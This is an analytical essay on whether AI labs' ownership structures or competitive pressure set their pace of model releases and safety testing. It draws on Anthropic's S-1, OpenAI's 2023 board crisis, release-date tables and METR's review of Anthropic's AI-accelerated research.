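Anthropic describes much of this pressure in its own S-1. According to Yeni Şafak, the company warns that precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. According to NDTV Profit, it also warns that other labs may not adopt similar measures and that its own approach may not fully deal with the resulting risks. The Los Angeles Times column quotes the company on its mission to benefit humanity: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose."

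Some of the warnings concern the time available for testing. Anthropic's models now help with its research, and the company says AI could therefore progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models," according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu concludes that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

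Lawyers write this part of a filing to protect the company from lawsuits, so they list anything that might hurt the share price, however unlikely. The passages show that Anthropic considers competitive pressure a real risk to its business, but they are little evidence of how often it gives in to that pressure. thezvi thinks the company is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to look as much like a normal business as possible. If he is right, the filing overstates how much competition constrains Anthropic.

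Anthropic's statements to investors about slowing down are more informative, because they concern the company's own plans. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company even if no other lab does, but it will slow AI progress only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also reads the S-1 as building the business plan around "closing the loop", which means getting AI to do the research that produces better AI. Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

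Amodei's promise to take as long as safety requires is compatible with this, since a lab can hold back one risky model without slowing its research overall. The two would conflict if several models in a row needed extra time while rivals kept going, because Anthropic would then, in practice, be slowing down alone.

Anthropic had already made a similar argument about its Responsible Scaling Policy. When it dropped its pledge to pause development in February 2026, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow AI down without help from regulators. This agreement between labs with such different owners fits the view that competition overrides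 ownership, but it would also fit if both companies were using competition as a convenient excuse.

### Whether the race has a finish line

In the race model, a single winner takes everything. Arbel and Tokson deny that real AI competition works like this, and much of their argument about countries applies to companies too. AI knowledge spreads quickly through papers, products and departing staff. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released one of its own just four months later. AI products also have few network effects (they don't become much more useful to each customer as more people use them), so an early lead doesn't lock customers in.

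If this objection is right, losing does a lab little harm, and its enmity, *e*, should be small. In the example with five teams and μ = 2, any enmity up to 0.4 is compatible with complete safety. Labs that race anyway would be making a mistake or looking for an excuse, and an owner who understood this could tell management to take its time. Ownership would therefore have more influence than the competition view allows.

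Defenders of the competition view can reply that companies can race without a finish line. Each release is a small contest for the next few months' revenue, and a lead that lasts four months has to be won again three times a year. This convincingly explains why labs hurry their launches. It explains less well why a lab would accept a serious chance of catastrophe, because the prize in each contest is only a few months' sales. A lab also loses less by delaying when knowledge spreads between labs, since it can soon catch up.

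The more worrying reply is that a lab whose AI improved itself might extend its lead so fast that nobody could catch up, which would give the race a finish line. Arbel and Tokson consider this a possible exception but doubt that the lead would last. They expect diminishing returns, shortages of hardware and electricity, and competitors that catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves.

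But racing depends on whether the labs believe in the exception. Anthropic's plan to close the loop suggests that its leaders take it seriously, and a lab that expects a decisive lead will behave as if there were a finish line, even if there is none. Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that governments can start a race by believing they are in one.

### What the view predicts

If competition overrides ownership, labs in the same market position should behave alike. When a rival is about to launch a better model, a mission-bound lab and an equally placed listed company should cut their testing time by similar fractions. Each lab's plans for computing power should follow its rivals' plans, and the share of its resources spent on safety should fall when competition intensifies. A lab should accept a costly delay mainly when it has a comfortable lead or its competitors are also delaying. Its behavior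 should change with its market position even under the same owners, and a new ownership form should have no effect if that position stays the same.

Release counts are loosely consistent with this view. During September 2026, when several AI chief executives were calling for a slower pace, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI subsidiary together released or updated at least 10 to 12 models, and ten Chinese companies released 16, according to NDTV. Labs with very different owners all kept releasing models. But the counts mix small updates with major models, and we can't tell from them whether any of the labs would have moved more slowly without competitors.

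Better evidence against the view would be a mission-bound lab that kept its testing time steady while equally capable rivals cut theirs, and was still at the frontier several releases later. Staying at the frontier is essential because the competition view predicts that a careful lab will soon fall behind.

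## The view that founders and their backers determine both ownership and pace

Even if a mission-bound lab kept its testing steady while its rivals cut theirs, and stayed at the frontier, its ownership form might have played no part. Founders who fear what AI could do are more likely to put a trust or a charity in charge of their lab and to test a model for another month. Their fear would explain both choices, and they might have been just as careful running an ordinary company.

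Statisticians call a common cause like this a confounder. A hypothetical example with 20 labs shows how misleading it can be. Half have worried founders and half have unworried ones. Eight of the ten worried founders choose a mission-bound form, and so do two of the unworried ones, perhaps because it helps with recruiting. When a rival catches up, worried founders cut their testing by 20% and unworried founders cut it by 50%, whatever form they chose.

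| | Mission-bound labs | Other labs |
|---|---|---|
| Worried founders | 8 labs, each cuts 20% | 2 labs, each cuts 20% |
| Unworried founders | 2 labs, each cuts 50% | 8 labs, each cuts 50% |
| Average cut | 26% | 44% |

Ownership form has no effect on racing in this example, so converting every lab to a mission-bound form would change nothing. An outsider who saw only the bottom row would still conclude that mission-bound labs race much less. To avoid this mistake, the outsider would have to compare labs with the same kind of founder, and there are too few real labs to do that well.

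It is also hard to tell which founders are worried. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, all spoke in favour of restraint in September 2026. Their four labs have four different ownership forms. Musk also signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and founded xAI the same year. Either worry doesn't lead founders to any particular ownership form, or their public statements are a poor guide to how worried they are.

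A defender of this view would probably say that real worry shows in what a founder gives up. That is reasonable, but the evidence has to come from before the lab had anything to release. If we call a founder worried only after he has delayed a model, then "worried founders are cautious" is true by definition.

### The founders who left OpenAI

Anthropic's history is evidence for this view, because its founders' concerns came before the company and its charter. In late 2020 Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned along with six senior colleagues, and seven more staff soon joined them. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) attributes the split to disagreements about safety. According to one person who spoke to TIME, Amodei distrusted Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

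The early backers shared some of these concerns. They included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. TIME links both to effective altruism, a movement whose members were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. Investors like these are more likely to accept a charter that might cost them money and less likely to complain about a delay.

The order of events suggests that the founders, more than the ownership form, determined the pace. In 2020 OpenAI had the stricter form on paper, since a nonprofit controlled it and investors' returns were capped. Yet the people most worried about safety left it for Anthropic, a PBC with no cap. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can hardly have been the reason Amodei held back the first Claude in 2022, because even two years later it could elect only one of Anthropic's five directors. The PBC charter was already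 in place and may have helped. But Anthropic was a startup of about 50 people whose backers shared Amodei's worries, so it probably didn't need much legal protection from those backers.

The departures also left OpenAI with fewer people who would argue for caution, so the two labs' behavior may have diverged further even though OpenAI's ownership form had not changed.

### When pace shapes ownership

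The pace a lab wants can also shape its ownership. A lab that wants to grow faster needs more money, and it can raise more if it offers investors a return. OpenAI's board gave this as the reason for the company's 2019 restructuring. Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026) reports testimony that Musk told OpenAI in 2018 that it had no chance of success because of the computing power it would need. The testimony was given at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman told the same court Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. If both accounts are right, the founders were arguing mainly about who would control a better-funded lab.

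Someone who found that labs with outside investors grow faster could therefore have the causation backwards. The ambition to grow came first, and the new ownership form was a way to pay for that growth. Founders who are content to move slowly can keep their lab a nonprofit because it needs less money.

But the two directions can reinforce each other. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that its investments in OpenAI were commercial from the start, not donations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. A lab may take on such a partner to move faster, and then have to keep moving fast because the partner expects a return.

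### The November 2023 board crisis

OpenAI's board crisis is the best-documented case of conflict between a lab's legal form and its leader. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed the other two, Brockman and Altman, from the board and dismissed Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered the board's work. Three of the four directors who removed them were independent and held no equity in the company, and the fourth was its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

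Brockman quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures, including the director of research. The board had made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but according to VentureBeat, she reportedly sided with Altman over the weekend, as did many investors. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

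Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI staff into a new subsidiary. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he had feared the company would be destroyed. By Tuesday night the board had agreed to take Altman back, and two of its three independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left.

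OpenAI's directors lost because the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them, which would have left the board in legal control of a lab with hardly any researchers. Nobody had outvoted the directors or beaten them in court, and the law firm WilmerHale later found that they had acted within their discretion, according to a summary that OpenAI published. The board had the right to make the decision (formal control) but not the ability to make it last (actual control).

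Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's return, while McCauley recalled that Nadella wanted things to go back to how they had been. Either way, the job offer mattered because it made the employees' threat easy to carry out.

The outcome fits the founders' view, since loyalty to one leader overrode the legal form. It fits the competition view nearly as well, because employees can credibly threaten to leave only if another employer would hire them. The directors also weakened their own position. WilmerHale found that they had acted hastily, without warning important partners, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. A board with a documented case and a successor whom the staff accepted might have won.

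The crisis provides much less evidence about racing. WilmerHale found that the board's decision to remove Altman did not arise from concerns about safety or "the pace of development." WilmerHale conducted its review for a committee of the new board, which had an interest in closing the matter, but an appointee and a member of the old board gave similar accounts. Shear (2023), who had asked about the reasons before he took the job, wrote that the board did not remove Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety." According to CBS News, Toner testified in 2026 that there was no single cause, and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

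Other evidence links safety more closely to the dispute. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* relayed an unnamed Bloomberg source's claim that Altman and the board had disagreed about commercialisation, safety and speed. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to get much higher (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

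A dispute about candour may matter a great deal for safety, because a board that can't rely on its chief executive can't tell whether he is skipping tests. But skipping a review is racing only if a close rival was the reason, and none of this testimony establishes that. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so the trial didn't settle which account is right.

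### Labs where the founders hold the votes

If the board of Meta or SpaceX tried to dismiss the founder, he would probably replace its members before it mattered whether the staff supported them. Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares, and SpaceX gave Musk shares with extra votes before its listing. Either man can slow his lab down or speed it up, whatever its charter says about its purpose.

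Founder control protects a leader from shareholders, whether they want the company to move faster or more carefully. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety. It had spent years resisting activist shareholders who raised the subject at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times. The dispute did not concern racing between AI labs, but it is a counterexample to the idea that outside owners always push a company to take risks. A listed company without a controlling founder might have given in sooner.

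Anthropic's founders have some of the same protection. Each of the seven owned about 3.2% of the Class A shares after the offering, according to Financial Express, or roughly 22% in total. But the Class F share they hold together outvotes all the other shareholders on most matters. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four founders can decide how to vote it. No single founder can therefore act alone the way Musk can.

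This makes Anthropic's behavior hard to attribute to any one cause. If it held back a model while a rival pulled ahead, the founders' convictions, their protection from shareholders and the trust's power over the board could each explain the decision. Outsiders could separate the trust's influence from the founders' only if the two openly disagreed, and they haven't so far.

### Changing the leader or the form

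The cleanest test would be a lab that changed leaders but kept its ownership form and market position. If the lab then started or stopped protecting its testing time from competitive pressure, that would favour the founder view, because the other two views predict little change. The reverse test is a lab that changed its ownership form but kept its leader. Only the view that ownership form restrains racing predicts much change in that case.

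OpenAI changed its leader twice during the crisis. Murati and Shear each lasted only about two days, but Shear's case is still suggestive. In September 2023 he had written on X that if AI development was moving at a speed of 10, it should slow to 1 or 2. Two months later, while running OpenAI under its nonprofit board, he promised to keep serving its customers well and wrote that he wouldn't have taken the job "without board support for commercializing our awesome models." He had a frightened staff to calm, so his words are weak evidence of what he would have done, but they fit the competition view better than the view that a leader's beliefs set the pace.

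OpenAI's remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but Amodei turned the proposal down. The merger would have been a better test of this view, because it would have put people who had left OpenAI over safety in charge of it, possibly under the same nonprofit.

OpenAI's 2025 conversion comes closest to the reverse test, since its ownership form changed while Altman stayed in charge. A smaller change came in September 2024, when OpenAI removed Altman from its safety committee and gave the committee authority to delay launches, according to Fortune (2024). If leaders determine pace, this change should have had little effect on how OpenAI responded to rivals.

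Labs do not change leaders or ownership forms at random. A lab may make either change because competitors are pulling ahead, and its pace might then have changed even without the change in leader or form.

### How ownership form selects leaders

People who think ownership form matters can accept that leaders set the pace but argue that the form determines who leads. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's board. OpenAI's form let four people dismiss a co-founder, which nobody can do at Meta. This seems the best reply to the view that founders and their backers determine the pace, because it explains how form could affect pace even if no charter ever directly delayed a release.

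But selection can also work against caution. The directors who joined OpenAI's board after the crisis could pick their own successors and so shape the company's leadership for years. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In March 2024, the board added a former head of the Gates Foundation, a former Sony executive and the head of the delivery company Instacart. Zico Kolter, a professor who researches AI safety, joined that August.

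Directors also need to know what a leader is doing to judge whether to keep him. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leadership to keep the board informed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, sees early signs that the nonprofit is overseeing the new company less closely than was intended in the 2025 agreements, and suspects that the nonprofit lacks the staff and access to do more. The group concedes that much of the relevant information isn't public.

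The selection effect at Anthropic should grow with time. The founders now run the company under rules they helped write, but once Amodei leaves, a board elected mostly by the trust will choose his successor. If that successor maintains the same level of testing when a rival catches up, the founders' beliefs may still be the original cause, because the founders designed the trust. But those beliefs will have influenced testing through the ownership form.

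## Whether labs with different owners release models at different rates

How often a lab releases models is the easiest part of its pace to observe, but the measured rate depends heavily on what counts as a release.

### A rule for counting releases

In the tables below, a major release is a new version of a lab's general-purpose language model that the lab launched as its best public model so far. This excludes smaller and cheaper versions (such as Google's Flash models), variants that let the same model think for longer (OpenAI's Pro models), specialised coding models and updates that keep the old name. It also excludes models that were never released to the public, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The release date is launch day, even if only some customers had access at first.

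Most of the dates from 2025 onwards come from a list kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The earlier ones are mostly the labs' own launch dates.

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (14 Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (6 Nov) | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 Sep) | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) |
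| Anthropic | Claude (14 Mar), Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov) | Claude 3 Opus (4 Mar), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun) |
| Google | PaLM 2 (10 May), Gemini 1.0 (6 Dec) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (15 Feb) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), 3 Pro (18 Nov) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb) |
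| Meta | LLaMA (24 Feb), Llama 2 (18 Jul) | Llama 3 (18 Apr), Llama 3.1 (23 Jul) | Llama 4 (5 Apr) | Muse Spark (8 Apr) |
| xAI | Grok-1 (4 Nov) | Grok-1.5 (28 Mar), Grok-2 (13 Aug) | Grok 3 (17 Feb), Grok 4 (9 Jul), Grok 4.1 (17 Nov) | Grok 4.3 (17 Apr) |

Epoch's list and the table both end in June 2026. Later releases include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both in September. thezvi mentions Google's Argon and Meta's Wonder in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

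Some entries are judgement calls. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.5 as its best model for chat, but its reasoning models were better at mathematics. xAI often launches versions as betas, so someone else might count one or two more releases.

The next table gives the median number of days between major releases, with each interval assigned to the year in which it ended. The number of intervals is in brackets.

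| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 237 (1) | 156 (2) | 98 (5) | 67 (2) |
| Anthropic | 126 (2) | 106 (2) | 75 (5) | 56 (4) |
| Google | 210 (1) | 71 (1) | 238 (3) | 93 (1) |
| Meta | 144 (1) | 186 (2) | 256 (1) | 368 (1) |
| xAI | – | 142 (2) | 142 (3) | 151 (1) |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two mission-bound labs, have released models more often than the others since the start of 2025, and both have sped up every year. Excluding GPT-4.5 would raise OpenAI's 2025 median time between releases to only 106 days. These data don't support the idea that a nonprofit or a trust simply slows releases down.

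But labs differ widely in how much they improve a model before releasing a new version. On Epoch's main index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 7.3 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored less than one point higher than Opus 4.6. A lab that releases every small improvement as a new version will look faster than one that combines several into each release, even if their models improve at the same rate.

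### Counting only the models that set a record

A stricter rule is to count a release only if it beat every earlier model from any lab. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes this possible because it combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. Under this rule, Pro variants and coding models can count too.

According to Epoch's published scores, seven models set a record from GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025 to the end of June 2026.

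| Lab | Major releases | ECI records |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 6 | 0 |
| Google | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | 0 |

The two mission-bound labs look alike under the first rule, where Anthropic has the most releases. Under the second, which counts only releases that set a record, Anthropic has none and OpenAI has one about every eight weeks.

A model can lose its record when Epoch updates its index. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In a later edition, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.29 to 161.00. Epoch ranks models by its best estimate of their scores, and some of the differences are smaller than the index's margin of error.

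Epoch also measured how long each record lasted. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. The median time in the lead for these 17 was about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest of them, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, but in some of those changes a lab's new model replaced one of its own. GPT-5, for example, replaced OpenAI's o3-pro. Of the six changes after GPT-5's launch, only two moved the lead to a different lab: Google took it in November 2025, and OpenAI took it back 23 days later. The frequent changes are therefore weaker evidence of close competition than they seem. The small differences in score are better evidence, because they mean the second-place lab was usually close enough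 to put pressure on the leader.

### Testing for a reaction to rivals

Racing is a response to rivals, so the timing of releases matters more than their number. If labs hurry to answer each other, their launches should bunch together more than chance would produce. A test could go like this:

1. Choose a window, such as 14 days, and count how many releases came within that time after another lab's release.
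2. Shift each lab's whole calendar by a random number of days. This keeps the gaps between its own releases but breaks any link to its rivals' dates.
3. Count again, and repeat this several thousand times.
4. See how often the shifted calendars produce at least as much bunching as the real one.

A simpler version uses only the dates in the first table. The five labs made 26 major releases from January 2025 to June 2026, and 14 of them came within 14 days after another lab's. If each lab had picked its dates at random, we would expect about 10, with roughly a one in ten chance of 14 or more. With a seven-day window, the count is 8 and we would expect about 6 by chance, which is even weaker evidence. Two of the 14 releases came exactly 14 days after another lab's, so a 13-day window would have excluded them. These counts are at most a hint that labs respond to each other.

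| Lab or group | Releases within 14 days after a rival's | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 of 7 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic | 3 of 9 | 3.2 |
| Google, Meta and xAI | 6 of 10 | 4.4 |

The combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic is 8 of 16, or 50%, compared with 60% for the other three labs. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is larger than the gap between the pair and the other three, which would be unexpected if ownership form had a large effect. But moving one or two launches by a week would change these figures a lot, so a moderate effect is still possible.

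Even a clear pattern could have causes other than labs responding to each other's launches. Labs may prefer the same months, for instance to avoid holidays or to have something new for a conference. They also hear rumours about each other's plans, so a lab may launch just before a rival to get attention first. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 two days before OpenAI released GPT-5, and a test based only on what follows a launch would count OpenAI as the one reacting. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, both on 5 February 2026, so neither lab could have prepared its model in response to the other's launch.

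A quick response to a rival's release also doesn't prove that a lab dropped any precautions. The lab may have finished testing weeks earlier and been waiting for a good moment to launch. In that case, the rival's release affected when the lab launched but not how much it tested, and the lab was not racing in the sense that matters for safety.

### Why public dates can mislead

A model can have several plausible release dates. OpenAI first presented o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it to customers until 16 April 2025, and Epoch's list includes both dates. Epoch dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, while Anthropic announced it on 4 March. A difference of a few days doesn't matter for a yearly median, but it can change whether a release falls inside a 14-day window.

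Governments now also influence some release dates. *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions that the US government delayed Claude Fable with export controls and restricted the public release of GPT-5.6. A gap between a lab's releases may therefore have nothing to do with its owners or its caution.

Even when a lab chooses to release models less often, its reason can be unclear. OpenAI (2026) says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that its new safety requirements slow its releases. If that is right, longer intervals between releases would be a sign of caution. Patel (2026) describes a less reassuring possibility in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. A public launch takes a lot of work on safeguards, legal questions, user interfaces and skills that the lab's own researchers don't need. A lab that mainly wants to build its next model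 faster could skip that work by keeping its best model for its own staff, and it would then release less often because it was racing harder.

Internal deployment is the biggest problem for this indicator, since a lab can benefit from a model long before customers see it. For example, a chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* labels internal access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's release.

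### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had an unusually good view of this hidden progress. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of how much code staff produced, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few of their requests for data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment for such work, although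 labs give it access to their models and free usage.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure fell outside that interval, at 1.3 or 3.

Unreleased models matter for this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and newer internal models raised METR's estimate to 1.9. thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still claim that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the same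 rate.

Measuring release cadence would also have understated the change. Anthropic's median interval between releases fell from 75 days in 2025 to 56 days in the first half of 2026, so its releases became about 1.3 times as frequent.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considers that figure very uncertain. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because staff answered with little thought and partly because making individuals faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

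The benchmark result also has weaknesses. AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much better the models are at real work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress look like acceleration. Similarly, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises the possibility that Mythos reflected Anthropic catching up after being behind on Epoch's index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that Anthropic might tune its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

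According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. The 1.4 figure matters most for comparing owners, and it might mean that Anthropic has accelerated more than its rivals. But METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

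Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the hidden material. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

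If that second reason is sincere, the redactions are a precaution against a faster race, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would have removed much the same things. The access still let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data, and METR concluded that the public version understated how much the company's progress was accelerating.

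METR did not try to estimate how much of the acceleration was a response to competitors, so its result doesn't measure racing. If METR's judgement is sound, the review shows that a lab can speed up considerably without its public release dates revealing by how much.

### The gap between internal and public models

A chart in METR's report also allows a rough estimate of how far Anthropic's public models trail its internal ones. The chart dates an internal model from the day most employees could use it. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton subtracted the best public model's score from the best internal model's score for each day and averaged the differences. The period ran from late February 2026, when staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got Model 4.

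The average gap was about 5 AECI points. Accounting for the period when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable raises Brinton's figure to 5.4, and another adjustment lowers it to 4.5.

Points are hard to interpret, but thezvi treats a 1.5-point difference as about a month of progress in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so 5 points would be a little over three months. This conversion may understate progress in models built mainly to do research. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, but thezvi suspects that Anthropic left out general skills that the index measures and its researchers don't need.

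The three-month average also covers an unusual period, in which Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and the government interfered with Fable, so it is not a reliable estimate of Anthropic's normal delay. Patel expects the gap in ability between the leading labs' internal and public models to grow, because when progress speeds up, the same delay in months produces a larger gap.

A long gap before release can come from caution as well as from racing. A lab that tests a model for three extra months slows down if its staff don't use the model for research in the meantime. If they do use it, the lab loses some sales but keeps improving its next model. Brinton and Patel both want to prevent this use of unreleased models. Brinton would let labs use only publicly released models for research, and Patel would require 90 days of public use before a model could help build its successor.

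### Ownership and release rates

The mission-bound labs' short intervals between releases could be explained by their source of revenue rather than their charters. OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their money by selling access to their models, which earn the most while they are new. Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue, so they can wait longer between versions. One could separate the effects of ownership and revenue source by studying a nonprofit lab with a large endowment, or a listed company that sold only AI models and had no trust or charity above it, but none of the five labs fits either description.

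The release record is decent evidence that a mission-bound ownership form doesn't make a lab release slowly. But it can't reliably show whether such a form reduces racing, because launch timing is too noisy to reveal a moderate difference in how labs respond to rivals. A lab that starts releasing less often isn't necessarily showing restraint either, since its staff may be using better models than ever internally.

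A more useful record would show, for each lab's models, when most of the lab's staff could first use the model, when the public could, and how it scored on a common index. METR's chart comes close to this for Anthropic. With the same figures from Google or Meta, an outsider could see whether a lab that delayed its launches had also slowed its research.

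## Whether labs with different owners give safety testing different amounts of time

Testing time is a more direct sign of racing than release dates are, but people use the phrase for several different things:

- Internal testing is the work that the lab's own staff do before launch.
- External access is the number of days that an external evaluator, such as METR, can use the model before launch.
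- Early-version testing uses a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model that the lab is still training or adjusting.
- Final-version testing uses the same model that customers will get.

Staff and outsiders can each test an early version of a model or the final one, so a single model may have several testing times. OpenAI launched a coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on 19 November 2025. METR had received an early checkpoint on 4 November and a second one, which OpenAI later confirmed as final, on 7 November. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the second checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. METR reasonably calls this a two-week evaluation, but it received the final version only 12 days before launch and learned about the bug only a week before launch.

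The number of days also doesn't measure how much work the testers did, because forty people can do more in a week than two can in a month.

### OpenAI's record from GPT-4 to o3

People who say that OpenAI has cut its testing usually compare later models with GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023 after about six months of tests. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, notes that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe the model even earlier, in August 2022, but never stated how long each of them had access. The six months also include time OpenAI spent changing the model in response to what testers found.

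GPT-4's long testing period was useful. Windows Central relays a claim that testers found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only after two months of work. OpenAI also had little competition at the time, since GPT-4 went on to lead Epoch's index for almost a year. GPT-4 is therefore the closest available measurement of OpenAI's precautions when rivals were far behind.

GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, a procedure for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. In July, the Washington Post reported (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that testers had squeezed these evaluations into one week. "We basically failed at the process," said one person familiar with the matter. That person and two others said that OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date and that some safety staff felt pressure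 to meet it. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

OpenAI agreed with much of this account. A member of its preparedness team confirmed that the evaluations took one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed for several weeks and arranged for human testers in different cities to start as soon as the model was ready. In April, it had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

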